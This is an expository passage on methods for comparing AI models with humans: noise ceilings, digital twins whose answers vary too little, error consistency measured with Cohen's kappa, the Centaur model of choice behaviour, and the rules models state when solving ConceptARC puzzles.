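Researchers can estimate the ceiling on a model's score by predicting each person's answers from the group average. Including that person's own answers in the average makes the estimate too high, which gives an upper bound, and leaving them out makes it too low, which gives a lower bound. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) applies this procedure to judgments about how alike faces look. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*,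 a model whose score is not significantly below the ceiling cannot be rejected statistically, and finding any remaining faults would take more data.

Another method starts from how well people's ratings agree. If the ratings of two single people correlate at *r*, the average rating of *n* people has a reliability of

> *R* = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

which is the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate groups of that size. *SCRIBE* (2026) uses this relationship, the Spearman–Brown formula, and takes √*R* as the ceiling for a model compared with the average of *n* people. The square root comes from the fact that only one side of the comparison is noisy. If ratings contain a signal with variance *S* and noise with variance *N*, two noisy sets correlate at *S*/(*S* + *N*), and a noiseless model correlates with one noisy set at the square root of that.

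Suppose two people's ratings correlate at 0.30. A perfect model of their shared opinion would correlate at only 0.55 with one person's ratings, at 0.88 with the average of 8 people, and at 0.96 with the average of 25. So a model reported to "correlate at 0.55 with humans" could be perfect or mediocre, depending on how many people's ratings were averaged.

Instead of comparing people in pairs, researchers can split them into two groups. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of how authentic images look to people, randomly split 25 participants into groups of 12 and 13, and repeated this 20 times. Half a group gives a noisier average than the whole group, so the formula corrects the correlation between the halves upwards. If the halves correlate at 0.60, the reliability of the full group is 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.87. The study also lowers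 the ceiling to allow for possible noise in the model, for example when two copies with different random starting points give different scores.

These methods suit a model that makes the same prediction for everybody. A model of one particular person needs a different reference point, which researchers get by testing that person twice. For the A and B solvers, a model that makes the same prediction for everybody can do no better than 50%, so the coin-flip model is already at its ceiling. A personalised model could reach 100%, because each solver would give the same answers on a second test.

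Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked 1,052 American adults questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of US attitudes, then asked them again two weeks later. People gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Forgetting, uncertainty and real changes of mind could all have contributed to the changed answers.

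A retest figure is a useful benchmark, but a model can score above it. If a person answers yes on 70% of days and no on 30%, her answers on two independent days agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always predicts yes for her is right 70% of the time, using no information about her beyond her usual answer.

### Mean, spread and named individuals

A model can resemble people in the average of their answers, in how widely their answers vary, or in the answers each person gives. A model that matches people in one of these ways may not match them in the others. The table below uses invented data to show five people's answers to a question on a scale from 1 to 7, along with three models' reproductions of those answers.

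| | Answers, person by person | Mean | Spread (standard deviation) | Average miss | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 1.4 | | |
| Constant model | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.2 | none |
| Reversed model | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | −1 |
| Shifted model | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1 |

The constant model gets the mean exactly right, and the reversed model gets both the mean and the spread right but ranks everyone backwards. The shifted model is wrong about the mean and about all five people, but it is the only one a researcher could use to find out who agrees more strongly than whom. So even "individual accuracy" can mean either how close a model comes to each person's answer or how well it orders the people. On average, the shifted and constant models miss people's answers by nearly the same amount.

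### Too little variety

Language models have had particular trouble reproducing the variation between people. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had models play many different participants. With OpenAI's newer models of the time, most simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to obscure questions such as the melting temperature of aluminium (660 °C). Aher and colleagues called this a hyper-accuracy distortion and, because earlier models did not seem to have it, suspected that it came from the later training that made models more truthful.

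*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people's answers with those of language models instructed to answer as those same people. The models' answers still had a smaller standard deviation than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. On questions with objectively correct answers, the simulated people again tended to get everything right.

Park and colleagues first published their study in 2024, and the current version uses Opus 5.5. When the model received only demographic facts about each person, such as age, gender and race, the spread of its answers was 0.70 times that of the real participants. With long interviews and survey answers from each person, it rose to 0.87. The simulated people's opinions were also too strongly correlated. The average correlation between two survey answers was 0.12 among the participants, 0.36 in the demographic simulations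 and 0.21 in those based on interviews and survey answers. Newer models do not always reproduce the spread better, since the older GPT-4o lost little of it when it received only demographic facts.

A simulation with the right average but only 0.70 times the spread of human opinions leaves out most of the people with unusual views. If opinions follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of people lie more than two standard deviations above the average, but only 0.2% of simulated people lie beyond the same point. Someone using the simulation to estimate how many people would strongly oppose a policy could be wrong by a factor of ten.

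Too little spread also makes experimental effects look bigger, because researchers usually divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation. A spread 0.70 times the true one makes an effect look 1.4 times as large as it is. Across five experiments, Park and colleagues found that the demographic simulations overstated effects by a median factor of 8.2, and the richest simulations by 4.9, so most of the inflation must have had other causes. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who planned a study around an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

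### Digital twins

A digital twin, in this research, is a language model that is given detailed information about one real person and answers questions in that person's place. Peng and colleagues ran the largest test of digital twins to date, with 19 studies and 164 outcomes that they registered in advance. The outcomes ranged from people's willingness to share a news article to their views on hiring by algorithm. The twins ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and were based on people who had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background for an earlier project. Peng and colleagues invited these people back and asked them and their twins the same new questions.

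Accuracy is 1 minus the average miss as a fraction of the scale's length, so a one-point miss on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The correlation measures how well the twins ranked people on a given question.

| What the model received about each person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
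| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 was only modestly above the 0.629 that random answers reach, and the full twins did not significantly beat models given 14 demographic facts. Their correlation of 0.20 means that they accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. On the full set of outcomes, the twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to their own human counterparts' answers. Binz and colleagues likewise found that adding participants' details did not improve predictions of individual responses.

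Much of the difference between people on these questions probably could not be predicted from the information the twins had. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning program on the same 500 answers, together with other participants' responses to the new questions. The program needed about 180 such participants to match the twins' correlation, and with 650 its correlation was still below 0.29. Switching the twins to other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not raise their correlation above 0.23 either.

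Park and colleagues report much better results, and they repeat some of Peng and colleagues' tests. They gave the model a transcript of a two-hour interview with each person, survey answers, or both. On the General Social Survey, simulations with only demographic facts gave the person's own answer 60.4% of the time, barely more than the 59.3% from always choosing the most common answer. Simulations with both interviews and surveys did so 72.8% of the time, and a smaller model that they trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%. The richer simulations also agreed more often with the person they simulated (73%) than with a simulation that had no personal information (64%), which reverses one of Peng and colleagues' findings.

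Researchers often divide such results by the retest figure of 79.5%. On that scale, the best simulation without extra training scores 92%, but always choosing the most common answer scores 75%. It is fairer to say that this simulation closed about two thirds of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency, while the demographic simulation closed about a twentieth.

The improvement may be due as much to the test as to the newer model. People's attitudes on one part of a survey are a better guide to their attitudes on another part than to their behaviour in an unfamiliar experiment. A conventional program that learned from demographics and survey answers also reached 72.6%. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interviews, but they estimate that participants still gave the answer to about one in ten scored questions in their interviews. In games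 played for real money, predicting the average choice for everyone was at least as accurate as any simulation that relied on a prompt alone. Models trained on other participants' choices were slightly more accurate (an average error of 0.24 or 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.28), but they gave nearly everyone the same answer.

### When the average is the right target

Researchers studying a population often want the average. A company forecasting a town's electricity use doesn't need to predict each household's. Even then, a model can be no more accurate than asking a few people. Peng and colleagues found that their twins' average answer missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which they compare to the error from asking only ten people.

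Averaging is also reasonable when people follow the same pattern and differ mainly by noise. Individual data can be so noisy that a model fitted to one person mostly captures the noise. Estes and Maddox (2005), in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, treat the choice between individual and averaged data as a trade-off between risks. Researchers can use statistical tests to check whether participants differ too much to combine. If a test finds that they do, fitting a model to the average is inadvisable. If it doesn't, averaging may be acceptable, although a small study can easily miss a real difference.

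The average misleads when the claim is about how people solve a problem and they solve it in several ways, as the children did. It also misleads when the groups in it differ in size or in the tasks they attempt. In 1973 Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants to its graduate programmes and 35% of female applicants, which looked like discrimination. But in each of four departments that the textbook chapter lists, the admission rate was slightly or much higher for women than for men. Women had mostly applied to the departments that were hard to get into. A comparison between people and an AI system could go wrong in the same way if the people skipped the hardest puzzles and the system attempted them all.

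## Comparing answers, from accuracy to matching errors

Once researchers have chosen the reference humans and decided whether to average them, they can compare the humans' answers with an AI system's at three levels of detail. The coarsest is accuracy, or whether the system and the people get the same share of items right. A finer comparison is whether they show the same biases across conditions, such as whether the system also does worse on the kinds of question that people find hard. The finest is whether the system gets the same individual items wrong.

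Accuracy is the easiest measure to report and the least informative about resemblance, as o3's near-tie with people on ConceptARC puzzles showed. Geirhos and colleagues trace the approach of comparing answers item by item to David Green, who studied hearing in the 1960s. Green argued that a theory of perception should predict people's responses to individual stimuli, and he expected accuracy to become a poor measure once models were advanced enough.

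### Shared biases in logical reasoning

The argument "All metals conduct electricity; copper conducts electricity; so copper is a metal" is invalid, but people often accept arguments like it because the conclusion is true. They also tend to reject valid arguments with false conclusions, such as "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly." Psychologists call this a content effect, because an argument's content influences a judgment that should depend only on its form.

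In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported that large language models, like people, showed content effects, reasoning more accurately when the believable answer was also the logical one. Tiwalayo Eisape and colleagues later gave syllogisms (short arguments with two premises) to people and to Google's PaLM 2 models. The larger models reasoned more logically than both the smaller ones and the people, but even the largest made some of the systematic errors that people make. Developers have since replaced all these models, but the pattern is the same as in the invented example with novices and experts.

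A model can share a bias with people without sharing their errors. Suppose a test has 50 syllogisms in which logic and common sense agree and 50 in which they conflict. A person and a model each get 90% of the first set and 60% of the second right, so each misses 5 items in the first and 20 in the second. The model might miss the same 25 items as the person or 25 completely different ones, and its accuracy and content effect would be the same either way.

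### Calculating error consistency

Error consistency relies on Cohen's kappa, which social scientists have long used to measure how well two people agree when they classify the same things. Geirhos and colleagues applied it to whether each answer is right or wrong.

Suppose two solvers answer the same 100 items, and one gets 80 right and the other 70. There are 65 items that both get right and 15 that both get wrong, so their observed agreement is 0.80.

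Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If solvers with accuracies *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> made their errors independently, the share of items on which they would agree is

> expected agreement = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>).

Here that is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for the items both get right, plus 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for the items both get wrong, for a total of 0.62.

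Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be beyond chance:

> κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

For these solvers, kappa is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.18 / 0.38, or about 0.47. A kappa of 1 means two solvers get exactly the same items wrong, 0 means they agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

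Kappa for these two solvers can't reach 1, because one makes 20 errors and the other 30. Even if the second solver also misses all 20 items the first one misses, they disagree on 10 items. Their agreement is then 0.90 and kappa is 0.28 / 0.38, or 0.74.

| Items both solvers miss | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (the most possible) | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 6 (chance) | 0.62 | 0.00 |
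| 0 | 0.50 | −0.32 |

In the syllogism example, the expected agreement is 0.625. Kappa is 1 if the model misses the same 25 items as the person and −0.33 if it misses 25 different ones. If the model's errors are independent of the person's within each set of 50, the two agree on 82% of the items where logic and common sense agree and on 52% of the others. Overall agreement is then 67%, and kappa is 0.12. So kappa can be slightly above zero only because both solvers make more errors on the same kind of item. Calculating kappa separately for each set removes this effect.

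### A brain-inspired network that erred like an ordinary one

Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency to compare people with convolutional neural networks, image classifiers that scan a picture with small learned filters. People and networks both scored about 96% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which left few errors to compare. Most of the experiments therefore used line drawings, black silhouettes, and "cue conflict" pictures, which combine one object's shape with another's surface texture, such as a cat with elephant skin.

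Ten people saw each odd image for a fifth of a second and picked one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The networks had learned ImageNet's 1,000 narrower categories, so Geirhos and colleagues grouped these under the 16 and averaged the probabilities within each group.

The designers of CORnet-S, one of the networks, modelled it on the brain and included connections that feed a layer's output back into the network. They called it the "current best model of the primate ventral visual stream", the brain pathway that recognises objects. It scored well on Brain-Score, a benchmark that includes measures of similarity to brain activity. ResNet-50 was a standard network without such feedback.

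On 1,280 cue conflict images, the average kappa between two people was 0.331. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, and 0.066 between people and CORnet-S. The two networks had a kappa of 0.711 with each other. The highest kappa between CORnet-S and any person was lower than the lowest kappa between any two people. AlexNet, a much simpler network from 2012, came slightly closer to people than CORnet-S did, at 0.080.

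More accurate networks were not reliably more consistent with people either. Among 16 standard networks, those that scored better on ImageNet were no more consistent with people on cue conflict images or line drawings. They were more consistent on silhouettes and less so on ordinary photographs, though only two people had classified the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely used different strategies.

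### Later vision models and doubts about the measure

In 2021 Geirhos and other colleagues tested 52 newer and older networks on 17 kinds of distorted image. Networks trained on larger and more varied collections made more humanlike errors. The network most consistent with people was trained with CLIP, a method that uses internet pictures and their captions. However, people still agreed with one another more than with the networks.

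Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, checked how much of this ranking was noise by resampling the data thousands of times and recalculating every score. The difference between people and networks remained, but every network's 95% confidence interval overlapped with its neighbours' intervals. In the part of Brain-Score that uses error consistency, the CLIP network still ranked first, but any of the top ten could have been second.

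Kappa is noisy because it depends heavily on a small number of errors. For the solvers with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, a kappa of 0.47 from 100 items has a confidence interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.67. With 1,000 items, it narrows to about 0.41 to 0.53. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 items per solver, with accuracy around 75% and never above 90%. A thousand items is a demanding number for human participants, and the 2021 study used between 160 and 640 images in each condition.

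Kappa is also sensitive to differences in accuracy. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) shows that if two solvers' accuracies differ by *d*, kappa cannot exceed (1 − *d*)² / (1 + *d*²). A difference of 0.1 limits kappa to 0.80, and a difference of 0.3 limits it to 0.45. The limit for a particular pair of accuracies can be lower, as it was for the 0.8 and 0.7 solvers. When one solver gets everything right, kappa is 0 whatever the other does. Qian and colleagues suggest that newer networks' gains may come partly from this effect, because networks that cope better with odd images are closer to people in accuracy.

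But a difference in accuracy probably cannot explain the whole gap between people and the older networks. Klein and colleagues show that when two solvers are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of items on which one could have copied the other's result, right or wrong, while answering independently on the rest. A kappa of 0.331 is therefore like copying on about a third of the items. When accuracies differ, kappa equals this share times a correction factor. On the silhouettes, people averaged 75% correct and the networks 54%, which gives a factor of 0.78. A network that copied a person's results on a third of the items would still have had a kappa of about 0.26.

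Klein and colleagues also suggest removing the factor by choosing items that people get right exactly half the time. Kappa then equals the copied share, however accurate the network is. The limit still applies, so a network that gets 90% of such items right cannot have a kappa above 0.20.

Qian and colleagues also question the high consistency between networks. When they re-examined the line-drawing data, they found that averaging the 1,000 categories into 16 made the networks favour some answers over others, and networks that favour the same answers will miss many of the same images. The consistency between networks fell when they read out the networks' answers in a different way. They did not show that the same applies to the 0.711 on cue conflict images, but that figure may well be inflated too.

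Qian and colleagues instead measure how strongly each observer leans towards one category on each image, and correlate the leanings of two observers. They estimated these leanings from internal activity and compared networks with two macaque monkeys. Networks trained on larger image collections were no closer to the monkeys than other networks, and on average slightly further away. With only two animals, this is limited evidence against the behavioural trend in people.

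### Same errors, different procedures

Just as different procedures can produce identical sorted lists, they can also produce errors on the same problems. Suppose Ana and Ben are solving 52 − 38, which is 14. Ana always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger one, so she gets 26. Ben borrows correctly but forgets to reduce the next column, so he gets 24. Both succeed whenever a two-digit problem needs no borrowing and fail whenever it does, so their kappa is 1.

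Their wrong answers differ in this case, but kappa does not reflect the difference because it is based only on whether each answer is right or wrong. Comparing the wrong answers themselves would be a stricter test, but it would not always distinguish Ana from Ben either. Both answer 25 to 52 − 37 and to 63 − 48, so a test with only problems like these could not tell them apart.

Errors can also match because of the test items. A blurred photograph is hard for almost any method of recognising objects. If the answer key is wrong, two solvers who both give the correct answer will appear to share an error.

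Geirhos and colleagues call consistent errors *necessary* for a shared strategy, but zero consistency implies different strategies only if the errors come from the strategy. If two people add numbers in exactly the same way and each makes a random slip on one problem in ten, their slips will rarely fall on the same problems, and their kappa will be about 0. The kappa between people therefore serves as a noise ceiling. On cue conflict images it was 0.331, so people's errors there are partly systematic, and a network whose kappa with people is near 0.07 is missing much of that shared pattern.

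### Predicting a person's next choice

Error consistency needs right and wrong answers, which many psychology experiments do not have. For example, a participant may choose between two gambles or decide whether to keep playing a slot machine that has paid well. In such experiments, researchers often use the negative log-likelihood to measure how well a model predicts each choice.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a model called Centaur for this purpose. They trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B further on Psych-101, a set of written transcripts from 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. Training adjusted the model based only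 on how well it predicted the person's choices. It left Llama's original parameters unchanged and added 0.15% as many new ones.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments not in its training data. In the table, lower numbers mean better predictions. The cognitive models are ones psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task.

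| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A score of 0.44 means the person's actual choice was given a typical probability of about 64%, and 0.56 means about 57%. Centaur predicted new participants better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments that had such a model. The test with the new story is fairly mild, because it replaced spaceships with magic carpets in a game Centaur had seen before. The logic questions were a kind of task that Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data.

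The cognitive models were at a disadvantage in these comparisons. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately, but here everyone shared one set of parameters, which for new experiments came from the most similar experiment in the training data. On the three-option game, the cognitive model scored 0.98, only slightly better than the 1.10 expected from random guessing, so the comparison with Llama is more informative there.

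### Generating behaviour unaided

In the prediction tests, Centaur sees everything a person has done so far and guesses only the next choice. If it guesses wrong, the person's real choice goes into the transcript before the next guess. A model can do well under these conditions without being able to behave like a person on its own.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain this with a game in which a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and halfway through, the payout rates swap without warning. Suppose a person plays the better machine for 50 rounds, needs five more to notice the swap, and then switches for good. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If it gives repetition a probability of 95%, its average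 negative log-likelihood is about 0.08, an excellent score.

When the same model plays by itself, it starts with a random machine and switches machines at random about once every 20 rounds, whatever they pay. Over 100 rounds it would win about 50 times, and the person would win about 77 times.

Binz and colleagues recognize this difference and call unaided simulation a much stronger test. They ran Centaur in three experiments, feeding its own choices back to it. In a slot-machine game called the horizon task, it earned an average of 54.1 points, and people earned 52.8. It also explored uncertain options about as much as people did. In a game that separates people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever earned a reward last time, Centaur's simulated players included planners, repeaters and mixtures of the two, as the human group did, so it matched the variety among players as well as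 their average. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also concludes that Centaur reproduces the structure of people's suboptimal play in this game.

Namazova and colleagues ran their own simulations on three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. In the game with the swap, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama but adapted to the swap less clearly when it played unaided. In some runs it never switched machines, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama's unaided play was closer to the target. However, the target was a simple learning formula that the researchers had programmed, so this result shows how Centaur differs from a standard theory of learning but doesn't directly show how it differs from people.

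The horizon task comparison used human data. In this game, people with six free choices explore more at first than people with only one, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model, but it did not show this effect when it played the game itself. It also did not improve over the six choices the way people do.

This conflicts with what Binz and colleagues found on the same task. The results may differ partly because the two groups measured different things, since similar average earnings can hide different patterns from one choice to the next. But Binz and colleagues also reported humanlike exploration, and it is hard to see how both groups could be right about that.

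The last task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. A player uses feedback to work out the rule for sorting cards, such as by colour or shape, and the rule then changes without warning. People sometimes stick to the old rule or lose track of the right one, and Centaur made far more errors of both types. A specialised model also predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. Centaur is a reasonable choice for forecasting a participant's next move in a familiar experiment, but these results are a good reason not to replace participants with it in a new one.

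### Changing the instructions

People given different instructions usually behave differently. Xie and Zhu reported in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that, even without crucial parts of the instructions, Centaur still predicted choices much better than cognitive models. Liu and Ding (2025) went further in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, using the four tasks on which Centaur had done best.

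One condition removed the instructions but kept the description of each round. Another replaced the instructions with an order to choose the letter J every time. The harshest condition removed everything except the person's previous choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks in the first two conditions and on two of the four when it saw only the choices.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical patterns in the data, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate choices. Removing the instructions is weak evidence for this, because the description of each round still includes what the person chose and how many points it earned, and a reader could work out most of the game from that. Centaur's response to the order to choose J is stronger evidence. A participant who obeyed the order would press J every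 time, but Centaur went on predicting the choices of people who had never received it. However, Centaur had been trained only to predict what participants actually did.

On two tasks, a model that saw only choices and no rewards predicted people better than cognitive models that could see the rewards, which suggests that those cognitive models leave out regularities such as habit. Liu and Ding also found that Centaur did best with the original text in every comparison, so it makes some use of the context. They do not reject the general approach, but they want researchers to test such models on unusual inputs.

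### Memory, reaction time and the authors' replies

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur under conditions that no person could handle. According to a news report quoted in a blog post, *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people usually manage about seven. It could also be made to give reaction times of 1 millisecond. O'Grady (2025), in a news article for *Science*, mentions both criticisms.

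A language model has its whole input available when it answers, so it can repeat a list without holding it in mind as a person must. This partly explains the digit result. Psych-101 includes a digit-span experiment, which *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) uses, among others, to evaluate smaller models of the same type. Centaur could therefore learn how people do on lists of ordinary length, but it evidently did not learn that people's limit also applies to a list of 256.

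In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues value Psych-101 as a resource but argue that Centaur behaves implausibly under simple changes because it lacks the basic constraints of human cognition. They also say that Binz and colleagues did not test it severely enough, and that it would explain little even if it passed severe tests. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) likewise describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

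Marcel Binz conceded part of this on the day the paper came out. He told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". His comment addresses the complaint about theory but not the results on digits, altered instructions or unaided play, most of which came later. The paper responds to the charge that prediction explains nothing with an example of how a model like Centaur could help to build a theory.

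In the example, people chose between two products on the basis of four expert ratings. Binz and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to describe how participants had decided. Its answer was that they picked the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formula, which fitted the choices better than the strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur (a score of 181.7 against 72.5, where lower is better). They then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A new formula that blended the two considerations scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and a person can read and understand it. Centaur's predictions were accurate enough to help the researchers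 find the choices their explanation got wrong, and this would have been useful even if Centaur did not decide the way people do.

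## Comparing the strategies that people and models report

Ana and Ben fail the same subtraction problems for different reasons, which a teacher could discover by asking them to talk through their work. Such reports are evidence about process match, and researchers compared them with the steps of computer programs long before language models could explain their own answers.

### Thinking aloud

In *GPS*, Newell and Simon (1961) presented the General Problem Solver as a program that simulates human thought. The program looked for a difference between the current state of a problem and the goal, then chose an operation that reduces that kind of difference. If it could not yet apply the operation, its next goal was to make the operation applicable. Newell and Simon had people work on the same problems, such as turning one logical expression into another with a fixed list of rules, and asked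 them to talk as they worked.

They excluded processes that people cannot carry out, such as very rapid arithmetic. They looked for differences between the program's steps and the person's, changed the program to reduce them, and then moved on to other tasks.

To make the comparison, a researcher records and transcribes what the person says, cuts the transcript into short pieces, and codes each piece by what the person is doing, such as setting a goal or applying an operation. Transcripts can run to hundreds of utterances. Waterman and Newell tried to automate the work with PAS-I, a program that turned a person's talk into a description of what the person knew at each point.

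In an invented example, a student thinks aloud while solving 2(*x* + 3) = 14. Program A multiplies out the bracket, subtracts 6 and divides by 2. Program B divides by 2 and subtracts 3. Both start with the goal of removing the bracket, and both find that *x* is 4.

| What the student says | Code | In program A? | In program B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I want rid of that bracket" | sets a goal | yes | yes |
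| "I could multiply it out" | considers an operation | no, it does it | no |
| "No, that takes longer" | rejects the operation | no | no |
| "Halve both sides" | divides by 2 | yes, at the end | yes |
| "Then take off three" | subtracts 3 | no | yes |

Program A reproduces two of the student's five steps and program B three, so B is the better model of this student. The researcher could improve B by making it consider multiplying out and then reject it. But the improved program would need testing on a new transcript, since it would fit this one by design. Coders who know what a program does can also read its steps into vague remarks. One safeguard is to have two people code the same transcript separately and measure their agreement with kappa.

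### Rules for the ConceptARC puzzles

The ConceptARC study applies the same idea on a larger scale, with one written rule per answer instead of a transcript. The benchmark's 480 items cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle. Beger and colleagues tested three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to give the output grid and state in words the rule that produced it. The people in the earlier study had done the same, but the experimenters kept a person's rule only if that person got the puzzle right.

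One team member sorted each rule into one of three categories, and a second reviewed the choice. An intended rule captures the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, an unintended rule fits the examples in some other way, and a wrong rule does not fit the examples.

All three categories turned up on a single puzzle, where the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. Claude stated that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and delete the first two. This worked on the examples, so it counts as unintended, but it gave the wrong test grid. o3's rule was to delete all the smallest shapes, which did not fit the examples.

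An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells and the output is a single cell. One person wrote, "Select the colour that is in the middle of the input." Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. Suppose the row is 1, 5, 8. Each number appears once and the second smallest is 5, which is also in the middle. For the row 5, 1, 8, the person's rule gives 1 and Claude's gives 5. Claude's answer to the actual test was correct, so its score showed no sign of the difference. (o3 gave the intended rule here.)

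o3 got 77.1% of the puzzles right when they were given as numbers and it had no programming tool, compared with 73.0% for people. The table shows the setting with the tool, in which Beger and colleagues classified the rules of all three models. Its last two columns give the percentage of correct answers on puzzles given as numbers for the models and as pictures for people.

| | Correct, from numbers | Correct, from pictures | Unintended rule | Wrong rule |
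|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

For o3 and people, the last two columns add up to the 27% and 7% mentioned earlier. Without the tool, where o3 scored 77.1%, its combined share was about 32%. Nearly all of the difference between o3 and people is in the unintended rules, which fit the examples in a way the designers had not planned. People who got the answer right rarely gave such rules, but they were almost as likely as o3 to give a rule that did not fit the examples.

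Many of the unintended rules depended on the numbers that stood for the colours. Others followed chains of neighbouring cells to check whether something was inside a shape, or listed a separate case for each example. On puzzles about which shape lies at the bottom of a stack, about 71% of the models' rules that fitted the examples were unintended, and few mentioned depth. One of Claude's rules picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle, because a shape partly covered by others shows fewer cells.

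### The right rule and the wrong grid

When the models received pictures, they looked worse judged by accuracy than by the rules they stated. o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid on 29.2%. The corresponding figures were 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude.

o3's difference of about 11 points is the net result of two kinds of mismatch. On roughly 20% of the puzzles it stated the intended rule but got the grid wrong, and on roughly 9% it got the grid right with an unintended or wrong rule. Most of the wrong grids seem to come from poor vision. The models often misread the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in about half of o3's answers and three quarters of Gemini's. The programming tool helped o3 considerably, probably because it let o3 use image-processing software.

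Presentation also seems to matter less when we count intended rules instead of correct grids. When the puzzles changed from numbers to pictures, o3's accuracy fell by 46 points, but the share of its rules that were the intended ones, across right and wrong answers, fell by 17 points, from about 57% to 40%. Accuracy overstated o3's competence when the puzzles were numbers and understated it when they were pictures.

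### Problems with the comparison

People saw pictures, whereas the models' 27% comes from number grids. The pictures did not show the colours' code numbers, so people could not use some unintended rules, such as sorting colours by those numbers. People given number grids might have used these rules too. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that claims about humanlike reasoning in AI rested on scores from the same number format. That is a fair criticism of those claims, but it does not establish how much of the difference between 27% and 7% is due to the solver and how much to the format.

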